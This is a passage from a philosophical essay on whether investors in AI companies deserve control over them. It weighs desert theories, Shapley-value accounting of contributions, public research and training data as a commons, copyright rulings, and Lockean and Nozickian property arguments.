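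Judgement is a better basis for desert than mere ownership, but it does not grow with the sum invested. Suppose two people realise equally early that a small laboratory will succeed. One invests $10,000, which is all she has, and the other invests $1 billion. They show the same foresight, and the second invests 100,000 times as much only because he had more money to begin with. If investors deserve rewards for their judgement, the billionaire deserves no more than the other investor.

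Saving is also a weak basis for the largest investors' claims of desert. Kershnar rejects postponed gratification as a basis for desert because it is not clear why it should matter when people enjoy their money, unless the delay benefits someone else. He also cites Schweickart's earlier point that beyond a certain level of wealth, waiting is no longer clearly a sacrifice. Even the very rich give something up when they forgo other uses of their money, but an ordinary return on the investment can compensate them for that.

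### Inherited and lucky wealth

An heir who invests an inherited billion in an AI company contributes as much money as an entrepreneur who invests a billion earned over thirty years. If desert depends only on contribution, the two deserve the same reward. Brouwer and Mulligan accept a version of this view, arguing that socially valuable contributions deserve a reward even when they arose from luck. The heir deserves much less if desert depends on effort or sacrifice, and so does an investor who became rich because an earlier holding happened to soar.

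Even on the contribution view, it matters whether the investor acquired the money justly. Kershnar compares two people who each provide a poor family with a car that its previous owner was not using. One lawfully repossessed the car after the owner stopped paying for it, and the other stole it. Kershnar thinks the first earns credit and the second probably does not. Desert therefore depends on a prior account of who rightfully owns what, so an investor cannot settle a dispute about property by appealing to desert. Kershnar simply assumes that existing property rights are broadly acceptable.

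It is also often unclear who the deserving investor is. Amazon invested company funds in Anthropic. Its executives exercised the judgement, but with other people's money. Its shareholders supplied the money, but most of them never chose Anthropic, and many hold Amazon shares only through a pension fund. Groups can sometimes deserve things, as a team can deserve to win, but here different people performed the acts that are supposed to earn the reward.

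### The problems of amount and kind

Even if investors earn something by supplying capital, Kershnar's two conditions on desert limit what it can be. It must be proportionate to what the person did, so someone who does a neighbour a kindness does not deserve an eternity in heaven. It must also be the right kind of thing, so winning a track meet does not make someone deserve high marks in academic courses. These problems of amount and kind are separate, since a runner who wins ten races still does not deserve an A in chemistry for winning them.

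According to Kershnar, the fitting reward for people who create economic value for others is economic value. That supports rewarding them with profit, but not with control. In his theory, capitalists already control production, and they use that control to make the contribution that earns the profit. An investor who has no control may therefore deserve less profit, but it does not follow that anyone should give that investor control.

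Hospitals have faced the problem of kind in practice. A donor who pays for an entire surgical wing might ask to decide which patients the surgeons treat first and how they operate. The donor plausibly deserves gratitude and public recognition, and can insist that the hospital spend the gift on surgery. American hospitals often give donors more than this. The NonProfit Times' *Ethical Issues Arise As Big Donors Get Personalized Service* describes a California hospital foundation that offers concierge benefits to people who commit $250,000 or more. But the guidelines of the Association for Healthcare Philanthropy, a body for hospital fundraisers, state that donors must never get preferential or faster clinical care by bypassing triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. If donors should not be able to move themselves up the queue, it is hard to see why they should be able to set the order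 for other patients.

Even a gift a thousand times larger would not justify the donor's request, because it would not teach the donor anything about surgery or make any patient's condition more or less urgent. *Ethical Philanthropy in Academic Psychiatry* (2006) draws a related contrast. Clinicians must apply their knowledge for the patient's benefit and set aside their own interests, while the ethics of philanthropy assumes that the donor and recipient are both strong enough to look after themselves. The donor's agreement is with the hospital, and the patients are not parties to it. A donor who was also a fine surgeon might well deserve a say in how the hospital operates, but because of their surgical skill rather than their gift.

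An investor could object that a donor gives money away whereas an investor buys something. Vaccines are a closer comparison, because those who finance them often expect doses in return. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chief executive of the drugmaker Sanofi suggested that countries which had funded a vaccine's development should get some priority. Muralidharan, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) defend this suggestion in *Funder priority for vaccines* and note that a significant minority of people in some surveys agree with it. They argue that funding a vaccine's development gives a country a weak claim of the kind associated with John Locke, who thought that people could come to own things by working on them. On this view, a contribution can earn more than money, such as earlier access to the thing the contributor helped to make.

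Even so, a claim to some of the doses is different from a right to decide who gets the rest. A government that asks for early doses for its own population is asking for a share of the product, whereas a financier who wants to choose which strangers receive the vaccine is asking for power over people who made no agreement with the financier. The corresponding distinction in AI is between early use of a model, which Microsoft obtained from OpenAI by contract, and the power to decide who else may use it. The vaccine argument somewhat supports an investor's claim to early use, but it does not support a claim to decide who else gets access.

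People other than funders also contribute to a vaccine. *Can HIV vaccines be shared fairly?*, a study of views in Tanzania, argues that countries whose people took part in trials have a moral claim to early access, partly because of the risks that participants ran. *Relational solidarity and COVID-19* points out that governments, state-funded institutions and charities all subsidise vaccine research, so no company or single government bears the whole cost. If contributing gave someone the right to allocate the doses, all of these parties would share that right and would need a way to settle their disagreements. They could not work out from the size of their contributions whether a nurse or a pensioner should get the next dose.

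Power is nonetheless sometimes a fitting reward. Feinberg's examples of desert include a hard-working public official who deserves promotion to a higher office. The official's hard work is both the basis for the promotion and evidence that they would do the new job well. Aristotle similarly argued that the best flutes should go to the best players. Supplying money is rarely evidence of this kind. It may show that someone is good at picking companies, which is some reason to let them pick more, but it is little reason to think they would be good at deciding what a powerful AI system should refuse to do.

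Miller's theory suggests another reason why the reward might not fit. Miller holds that different principles of justice apply to different kinds of human association. Desert applies in associations that people join for instrumental purposes, such as firms, while equality applies among citizens. So even if an investor deserved the largest say inside a company, it would not follow that they deserved the largest say in decisions that affect the public. Not everyone accepts this division, and a large AI company is hard to place within it because it is a firm whose decisions also affect the public. But an investor who relies on Miller's defence of market desert has to accept its limits or find another argument for going beyond them.

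### Control as protection for a return

A better argument for investors is that they need control to protect their return. A share of the profits is worth little if managers can pay the profits to themselves, sell the company's best assets cheaply to a friend, or issue so much new stock that the share shrinks to almost nothing. A contract can't list in advance every way managers might cheat. So if investors deserve a return, they seem to have a claim to whatever control they need to secure it. This argument avoids the problem of kind because it doesn't require control to be a fitting reward for supplying money.

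The argument supports giving investors a limited set of powers. They need reliable accounts and a right to sue. They also need a veto over deals in which insiders sit on both sides, and over new stock that would unfairly dilute their holdings. Anthropic's preferred stockholders had some protection against dilution before the listing. If managers persistently waste money, investors may also need the power to join together and remove them, but this does not require giving one investor a permanent majority on the board.

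Some investors supply capital with less control than this. Schweickart's *Economic Democracy* (1992) describes the Mondragon cooperatives in the Basque region of Spain, which employed nearly 20,000 workers by the late 1980s. Each worker had one vote in electing their firm's supervisory council, which appointed the managers. A cooperative bank supplied capital for expansion. Almost none of the new firms failed, which suggests that the bank did not need to choose the managers to protect its money. However, the bank belonged to the same movement as the firms, advised them closely and helped plan the region's development, so it had influence that an outside investor would lack.

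An investor who wants more security can also ask for a different contract. Ellerman (2007) argues in *On the Role of Capital in “Capitalist” and in Labor-Managed Firms* that owning capital does not by itself make anyone the residual claimant, because contracts determine who holds that position. A lender gets a fixed claim that comes ahead of the shareholders' claims. An investor who prefers stock has chosen a larger possible gain over a safer claim, and cannot then demand enough control to remove all the uncertainty that comes with stock.

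The difficult cases are decisions about the product that also affect the return. If an AI company delays a profitable model because it might help people commit serious crimes, its investors lose money, and they could argue that they need control over releases to protect what they earned. Kershnar's theory does not support this argument, because it holds that capitalists deserve profits for adding to general welfare and losses for reducing it. If releasing the model would do more harm than good, the investors would not deserve the profits from releasing it, so they could not claim control as a way to protect a deserved return.

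If the managers are wrong about the danger, the investors have a legitimate complaint. They could reasonably ask the company to explain its decision and to have someone competent review it. But their large financial interest in a particular answer makes them a poor choice to decide whether the danger is real. Their claim to protection also lasts only as long as they have something at stake. An investor who sells all their stock has collected the return and no longer needs control to protect it, however much they once contributed.

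## Contribution and how much each party produced

Even if contributing to an AI system can earn someone control of it, investors would still have to show that they contributed more than the researchers who designed the system, the people who wrote the text it learned from, and the governments that paid for much of the science behind it. Money is easy to count, but the other contributions have no equally simple unit, so comparing them requires a rule for dividing a joint product among the parties who made it. Economists have two well-known rules of this kind, and neither reliably gives investors the largest share.

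### Marginal product

The American economist John Bates Clark argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that in a competitive economy each input to production earns its marginal product, which is the output a firm would lose by using one unit less of that input. A farm hand's wage, for example, would equal the value of the grain the farm would lose with one fewer hand. Clark took this to mean that competition pays labour and capital what each of them creates. If that were right, investors' returns would show how much they contribute to AI.

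Clark's rule divides up the whole product only under a certain condition. Let *F* be the output that a firm gets from *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles the output, then a theorem of Euler's guarantees that

*F* = *K* × (marginal product of capital) + *L* × (marginal product of labour)

and paying every unit its marginal product uses up the output exactly. If doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, these payments add up to more than there is to share. AI may well be a case of this kind, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers, although serving them also takes compute.

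Even when the shares add up to the whole, they don't show who made what. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The exponents add up to one, so Clark's rule would credit researchers with 55 percent of the progress and compute with 45 percent. But the equation gives no progress if either input is missing. The percentages describe how progress responds to a little more of either input. They don't divide the progress into the researchers' part and the chips' part, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

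Investors often make the simpler claim that the product would not exist without their money. This is often true, but it concerns the loss of all the capital rather than one unit of it. Suppose an AI product worth 90 needs capital, researchers and data, and is worth nothing if any of them is missing. Removing all the capital would lose 90, so the marginal product of capital as a whole is 90, and the same is true of the researchers and the data. The three marginal products sum to 270, three times what the product is worth. Since the researchers and the data providers can truthfully make the same claim as the investors, the claim does not show that investors contributed most.

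### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that avoids this overcounting. Imagine that the parties join a project one at a time, and credit each with whatever value it adds when it arrives. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. For party *i* among *n* parties, the formula is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

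where the sum runs over every group *S* that *i* could join, |*S*| is the number of parties in that group, and *v*(*S*) is what the group can produce by itself.

Shapley proved that only his rule for dividing a joint product meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole product. Parties that would add the same amount to every group must get the same share. A party that would add nothing to any group must get nothing. If the parties take part in two separate projects, each party's total must be the sum of its shares in the two.

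Three parties can arrive in six orders. In the example, the first two to arrive add nothing, because the product needs all three, and the last adds 90. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

If a rival investor could fund the whole project just as well, the original investor's marginal product falls to 0, because the rival could replace it with no loss. The original investor then adds value only when the researchers and data have arrived and the rival has not. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, which gives a Shapley value of 2/24 × 90 = 7.5. The rival gets the same, and the researchers and data split the remaining 75.

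| Party | Marginal product, one investor | Shapley value, one investor | Marginal product, two investors | Shapley value, two investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original investor | 90 | 30 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Rival investor | – | – | 0 | 7.5 |
| Researchers | 90 | 30 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Data | 90 | 30 | 90 | 37.5 |
| Total | 270 | 90 | 180 | 90 |

With three interchangeable investors, each one's value falls to 3, even though the original investor's money would pay for the same things in all these cases. This is awkward for a claim of desert, because whether other people also had money is not a fact about the investor.

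Replaceability can also favour investors. With one investor and two equally good research teams, each team has a value of 7.5 and the investor has 37.5. How replaceable an investor is varies by company and by what the investor supplies. Anthropic could have replaced an investor more easily in late 2026 than OpenAI could, because OpenAI had a harder time raising money, and a chip supplier is harder to replace than an ordinary shareholder. Musk's money turned out to be replaceable, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2017.

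The values also depend on who acts together. Two investors who negotiate as one have a joint value of 30, twice what they have separately. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together in November 2023, they were far harder to replace than any one of them would have been alone. For these reasons, the Shapley value seems closer to a measure of bargaining strength than of what each party did.

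An investor could object that replaceability should not matter, and that the investor who actually paid should get the credit whatever a rival might have done. If two swimmers are ready to save a drowning child and one dives in, the child's parents don't owe that swimmer less because the other was standing by. The objection is persuasive, but it does not make the investor the largest contributor. Leaving out people who might have contributed but didn't brings back the case with one investor, in which capital, researchers and data get 30 each.

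The Shapley value also gives no extra credit for investing early. In the example, a party that arrives first adds nothing, because money without researchers or data produces no AI. Someone who thinks early backers deserve more has to argue from something else, such as the risk they took.

### What has made AI more capable

One could try to estimate each party's contribution more directly by measuring what drives progress in AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By this measure, a new method that needs a third of the compute to match last year's best model is worth as much as tripling the compute.

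Estimates of this progress differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI on a single scale, finds a gain of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The higher figures describe how quickly efficient models catch up with a level that others have already reached, and include improvements made after initial training.

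Whether software or compute contributed more could depend on which estimate of software progress one uses. Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year, and count every doubling equally whether it comes from software or compute. Software then accounts for 44 percent of the combined growth if it improves threefold a year, 56 percent if sixfold, and 75 percent if 60-fold.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the company's largest ones may have used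 more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures.

Comparing the contributions of algorithms and compute does not show whether researchers contributed more than investors. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and investors fund both the researchers and the compute those experiments use. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

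Spending is a poor measure of contribution too. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) cites estimates that Google spent about $190 million on training its 2023 model Gemini Ultra, and about $900 on training the original transformer, the 2017 design on which most later language models build. The $900 leaves out salaries and the research that led up to the final run, so the idea cost far more than that. Even so, few people would say that Gemini Ultra was 200,000 times as important as the transformer, which is roughly the ratio of the two training costs.

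Data complicate the comparison further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. These results may not hold for frontier models, since the largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ calculations. Patel and Han suggest that large models may depend less on carefully chosen text, and that better designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible.

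It is also unclear whom to credit for better data. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so volunteers did much of the sorting. By 2025, dataset builders were training software to pick out useful text from scrapes of the whole internet. The gain from data therefore comes from both other people's writing and the technical work of selecting it.

AI systems now contribute to AI research. According to Tadepalli, the AI evaluator METR attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute a company buys when its researchers become more productive. METR acknowledges significant uncertainty in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR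 found most informative. Whatever AI's share, crediting Claude's research to investors or researchers requires deciding who produced Claude, which raises the same problem of dividing credit for an earlier model.

### Public research and inherited knowledge

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often finance the early and most uncertain stages of a technology, before private investors are willing to. Her best-known example is the iPhone. American government agencies had funded work behind the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri, and Apple combined these technologies into a product. Mazzucato concludes that the public should share in the rewards as well as the risks, for example by keeping a stake in companies that benefit.

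AI fits this pattern fairly well. Furendal notes that academic institutions developed most notable AI models before the breakthroughs of the mid-2010s. In 2023, companies released 108 foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many uses), while academic institutions released 28. Companies took the lead when larger models began to cost more than universities could afford. But private laboratories also contributed basic ideas, including the transformer, so companies did more than scale up public research.

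One objection is that public funders intended their research for anyone to use, and that the public already gets a return through taxes and better products. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI companies took the research without permission, but it does not reduce the amount that public research contributed. Another objection is that private investors might have paid for the same research if governments had not. That would give governments a low marginal product, but an investor can hardly make this argument, because it also applies to any investor whom somebody else would have replaced.

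Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argue more broadly in *Unjust Deserts* (2008) that most of what people now produce depends on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, and that even the most talented person today adds only a little to it. Part of their evidence comes from the economist Robert Solow, who studied the American economy between 1909 and 1949. Output per hour roughly doubled, and Solow attributed about seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to greater use of capital. An AI researcher similarly starts with calculus, probability theory, programming languages and decades of work on neural networks, having paid for almost none of it.

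Solow's figure is weaker support than it looks. He calculated technical change as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital, so his figure includes inventions made during the period as well as inherited ones. Inherited knowledge was also available to everyone, so it cannot explain why one laboratory succeeded and another failed. An investor might argue that only contributions that explain such differences should count, but that test would also exclude electricity, which is available to every laboratory and still contributes to AI.

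The more serious difficulty is that most of the people who produced this knowledge are dead. Nobody alive today deserves credit for calculus, just as an heir doesn't deserve credit for earning a fortune. Alperovitz and Daly's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to reduce what investors and researchers can claim than as a reason to think the living public deserves the rest. They can answer that if nobody in particular deserves the inheritance, everyone should benefit from it. That may be right, but it is an argument about fairness that no longer depends much on the public's contribution.

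### Training data as a commons

Living people have a more direct claim to have contributed training data. Furendal thinks licences can deal with most of the problem when someone has deliberately made a particular work. For example, the digital artist Greg Rutkowski had posted many fantasy images online with detailed descriptions, which made them unusually useful for training. In 2022, users noticed that image generators often imitated his style. A developer could pay such an artist without changing who owns the AI.

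Licences work much less well for the forum posts, searches and clicks that people produce in everyday life. One person's data are worth very little until a company combines them with everyone else's. Furendal mentions companies that help people sell their data, but most users can earn only $5 to $15 a month this way. In Shapley value terms, each writer is almost perfectly replaceable, though the writers as a group are indispensable.

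People also agreed to hand over their data before they could know how it would be used. Programmers have answered each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to those answers and users complained, it cited a clause in its terms that made the answers its property. Many of the users had accepted those terms years before training data was widely known outside the field.

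Furendal therefore proposes treating data as a digital commons, a resource that belongs to people collectively. On this view, AI companies are enclosing the commons, as landowners once fenced off shared pasture, and owe compensation to everyone, including people who never wrote anything a developer used. Furendal's model is Thomas Paine, who argued in the 1790s that private ownership of land deprived other people of their share of the earth, and who proposed paying everyone a sum of money at the age of 21.

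A sceptic can reply that data are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Fencing a pasture keeps other people's sheep out, but others can still use a website after a company copies it. Developers also add labour when they clean and label the data and pay people to rate a model's answers so that it learns to give better ones. On Locke's view, this labour could give them a claim to own the result. Furendal suggests that the sceptic could compare data to a stream on which AI companies build hydroelectric plants. The companies own the electricity, but the water is still available to anyone who wants to build another plant.

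Furendal answers that good text may become scarcer. The first companies to collect text from the internet found it cheap, plentiful and almost entirely written by humans. Later companies will find more machine-written text, and training on it can make models worse. AI may also take readers and income away from news sites and other organizations that pay people to write well. If so, the companies are depleting the supply of good text, even though copying an article does not delete it.

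It is uncertain how much later AI systems will depend on human writing. Patel and Han report that AI laboratories now widely use machine-written training data, but they did not test how well it substitutes for human writing. If it works well, later companies may be able to do without much of the original commons. The public would still have contributed, because people's writing made the earlier models possible. Furendal adds that if the original data belonged to everyone, then the data those models generate arguably do too.

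The hydroelectric comparison is also weak because people wrote the text, whereas nobody made the stream. Non-rivalry is a good reply to the complaint that AI companies have taken something away from the public, but people can contribute without losing anything. A teacher who explains algebra to a class contributes to what the class learns and still knows algebra afterwards. Nobody denies that developers also contributed through the labour they added.

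### What developers have had to pay for

American courts have begun to decide when developers must pay for data. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that the courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The disputes are about fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

Anthropic has made the largest payment so far. A judge ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that in July another judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The settlement was a thousandth of Anthropic's value when it listed four months later. This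 fraction does not measure how much the books contributed to Claude, because the company was paying for piracy and paid the same amount for each book regardless of how much Claude learned from it.

The 2025 ruling may not protect other developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that this ruling and another that month, in a case against Meta, dealt only with the facts before each court.

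On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS, an AI start-up that had built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ruling the first American appellate decision on AI training and fair use. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, drawing on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

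Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies, since ROSS's system only retrieved existing passages. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a commentary for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks the ruling threatens companies whose models generate text. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are few other ways to express an idea.

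The case also shows that copyright has little to do with the size of a contribution. Westlaw and ROSS both depended on judicial opinions written at public expense. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the opinions, and ROSS could use about ten million of them for free. The law protected the summaries a company had added, but the public received nothing for the opinions themselves. There are good reasons to keep judicial opinions free, but as a result, the price a developer pays for its data is a poor measure of what the public contributed.

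### Control or payment for every contributor

None of the authors in the Anthropic settlement got a vote on what Claude does, and it would seem strange for a novelist to demand a seat on Anthropic's board because Claude had learned from her novel. Most people would say she was owed no more than payment. Furendal similarly concludes that the data commons argument shows that companies should compensate the public, and that a tax or a basic income might be enough. Furendal bases the case for public control on democracy instead.

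If payment is the right reward for the novelist's contribution, investors need to explain why theirs should earn control. The system needed both contributions, and no measure reliably shows that the investor's was larger. If contribution does earn control, writers, taxpayers and researchers have a claim to some of it too, and giving an investor decisive control would override their claims. If contribution earns only payment, an investor who holds stock already has the right kind of reward.

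An investor might answer that the public's contribution was unintentional. Someone who explained a programming error on a forum in 2012 was not trying to build AI, and people usually deserve less credit for side effects than for what they set out to do. This is a reasonable point about forum posts and clicks, but it does not apply to publicly funded AI researchers or to the people companies pay to rate a model's answers.

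The millions of people who contributed as taxpayers and writers cannot run a company together, but a government or a public fund could act for them. Many of the people behind the investors' money never act together either, and rely on managers in a similar way. A government or fund might act badly for the public, which would be a reason to doubt its competence but would not make the public's contribution any smaller.

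The investors' best answer is that they agreed to provide money in exchange for specified rights, while most people who wrote online asked for nothing in return. This difference may justify giving investors rights that other contributors lack, but those rights would come from the agreement rather than from how much the investors contributed.

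## Property in an AI company and its limits

Investors who rely on an agreement can argue that they acquired their holdings justly and that owners may direct what they own, without claiming that they contributed most. This argument depends on how people first come to own things and on what ownership allows them to do.

### Locke on labour

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke gave the most influential account of how ownership begins. He held that people own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs unclaimed land mixes that labour with something nobody owns and comes to own the result. Locke limited this right by requiring people to leave "enough, and as good" for others and to take no more than they can use before it spoils.

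This theory does not obviously support investors' claims, because researchers and engineers do most of the labour of building an AI system. Locke did allow a master to own the turf that a servant cuts, and on similar grounds a company can own what its employees make. But an investor's title depends on contracts in which employees sell their work to the company and the company sells shares to the investor, and the theory explains at most the first of these sales.

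Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, applies Locke's theory to AI and reaches some conclusions that investors may not like. Frazier expects people to adapt AI tools to their own values and work, and thinks this labour will support their claim to the personalised tools as property. Frazier also asks whether companies that gather increasingly scarce computing power violate Locke's rule against spoilage. The companies will almost certainly use their chips, so nothing spoils in the ordinary sense, but too little computing power may remain for basic research. Frazier still puts the burden of proof on governments that want to interfere.

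Locke thought that people had property before they had governments. Jeremy Bentham disagreed, and *Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "before the laws, there was no property". Bentham's view is hard to accept for an acorn in someone's hand, but it fits company stock well, because a nonvoting share exists only because the law lets a company issue one. Investors can still insist that their legal rights be enforced, but they cannot easily claim that those particular rights existed before the law that created them.

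### Nozick's entitlement theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rebuilt Locke's theory to depend much less on labour. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why someone who mixes something they own with something they don't should gain the second thing rather than lose the first. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea does not seem to become the owner of the sea, and has probably just wasted the juice.

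If labour earns ownership because it makes things more valuable, the labourer should own only the added value, not the whole object. A company that trains a model on centuries of other people's writing could then claim the value it added, but not necessarily all of the model's value. Nozick thinks nobody has devised a workable scheme of this kind, and he does not offer a complete rule for first acquisition himself.

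"Distributive Justice," a chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), sets out three principles. The first entitles people to what they justly take from an unowned state, and the second to what someone entitled to it freely gives or sells them. The third, rectification, governs how to repair the injustice when someone has acquired something by theft, force or fraud. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under these principles.

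On this theory, holdings can be just without matching what people deserve. Nozick calls a principle "patterned" if it requires shares to vary with some quality, such as merit, need or usefulness to society. He argues that free choices will upset any such pattern. Suppose everyone starts with the share your favourite pattern gives them, and a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. If the fans were entitled to their money, they were entitled to spend it this way, and restoring the pattern would mean stopping them or taking the money back.

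An investor can defend a fortune made on AI stock much as Nozick defends Wilt Chamberlain's earnings. But Nozick adds that other people have no complaint about the payments to Chamberlain because their own holdings have not changed. That is true of a sale of stock, but less clearly true if the company then releases a model that alters the lives of people who had no part in the sale.

Nozick defines a property right as the right to choose what happens to a thing from among the permissible options. In his example, the owner of a knife may leave it anywhere except in somebody's chest. Owning a model likewise gives no one the right to rob a bank with it, so an investor needs a further argument that a dangerous release is permissible.

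The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces Nozick's view of rights to the idea that people are separate and have only one life each, so nobody may sacrifice one person for the good of others. Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. The idea is a powerful reason not to kill or enslave anyone, but it gives less support to a shareholder who wants to block a safety rule, because a rule that reduces Amazon's profits doesn't take anyone's life.

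### Who is left worse off by AI

Locke's requirement to leave enough for others, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, creates a problem once something becomes scarce. Suppose Z is the first person who finds nothing left to take. Y took the last piece and left Z worse off, so Y had no right to it. But X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing Y could rightfully take, so X had no right either. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took a piece earlier, including the first person to fence a field.

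Nozick avoids this result by weakening the proviso. In his version, people may take something even if this leaves others with less to take for themselves, as long as it does not make others worse off by ending their free use of it. Anyone whose taking would break this rule may still go ahead if they compensate the people affected.

Many people who lose out because of AI have no complaint under the weaker proviso. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has lost them to a competitor, and Nozick expressly excludes losses from competition. A university that cannot afford enough chips has fewer opportunities, but it never had free use of them. Copying training data usually leaves others as free to use the data as before.

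Nozick's closest parallel to an AI model is a new drug. A medical researcher makes it from easily available chemicals and sells it only on their own terms. Sick people who cannot pay are no worse off than if nobody had made the drug, so the researcher does not violate the proviso. An AI company could make the same argument about people it refuses to serve.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researcher did not spread the disease. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals' computers, and the hospitals then have to buy AI to defend themselves, they may be worse off than if nobody had built the technology. The company selling the defence could not then tell them, as the researcher can tell the sick, that its invention left them no worse off, particularly if the attackers used its own model.

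Frontier AI also requires inputs that are much scarcer than ordinary chemicals. Nozick says that someone who may not take all the drinkable water in the world may not buy it all either. He expects this almost never to happen in a market, because each purchase raises the price of what is left. Governments can override this price effect. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes one possible arrangement in which a single favoured company develops AGI while governments restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust rules. He does not commit to this version over one with several companies. Investors in such a company could not easily rely on Nozick, who holds that forcibly excluding others from trade is one way to make a chain of transfers unjust.

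An owner's rights can also shrink without any wrongdoing. Nozick says that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, the Lockean proviso stops its owner from charging whatever price they like. *The Lockean Proviso* (2020) argues that the proviso seriously conflicts with the rest of Nozick's theory. The water hole illustrates the conflict, because its owner acquired it justly and still loses rights over it. An investor who accepts the proviso has to accept that a company could lose rights in the same way if it becomes the only source of something people need to survive.

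These judgements all depend on what one compares the present with. Nozick admits that he has not fixed the baseline, but he thinks it is so low that only a catastrophe would leave people below it. Many people may be better off than in a world without AI, but worse off than if a public agency had built the same system and shared the gains. Nozick can fairly reply that supporters of public ownership also have to explain how the public came to own the system.

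Nozick suggests limiting patents to roughly the time someone else would have needed to make the invention independently. By the same reasoning, if a rival would have built a similar model a year later, the first company's claim that nobody is worse off without access to its model weakens after that year. This objection matters less while rivals remain free to build their own models.

Nye (2020) argues for a higher baseline in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*. In Nye's example, five people swim from a shipwreck towards an island. Bill gets there first, fences it off and refuses to let the others ashore unless they become his slaves. Nye concludes that if owners' wealth traces back to an acquisition that left too little for others, the owners must help people escape destitution when they can do so fairly easily. Nye applies this to high earners who have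 benefited from AI and workers displaced by automation.

Bill's claim is clearly outrageous, but he took an island that the others would otherwise have used, whereas an AI company makes something new. Nye does not show in much detail that gains from AI ultimately come from taking something in a similar way. If they do, Nye proposes taxes and more power for workers as remedies.

How much other people lose may also depend on whether chips stay scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models how ownership of compute affects people's access to scarce assets such as land. In one version, producers get more and more output from a fixed stock of compute, and the income from owning it falls from 64.28 to almost nothing. In another, compute sets a hard limit on production, and the income rises from 445.50 to 606.53. Concentrated ownership has a lasting effect on access only when compute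 keeps earning this income. The figures depend on the model's chosen assumptions, so they do not predict which case will occur.

### What investors bought

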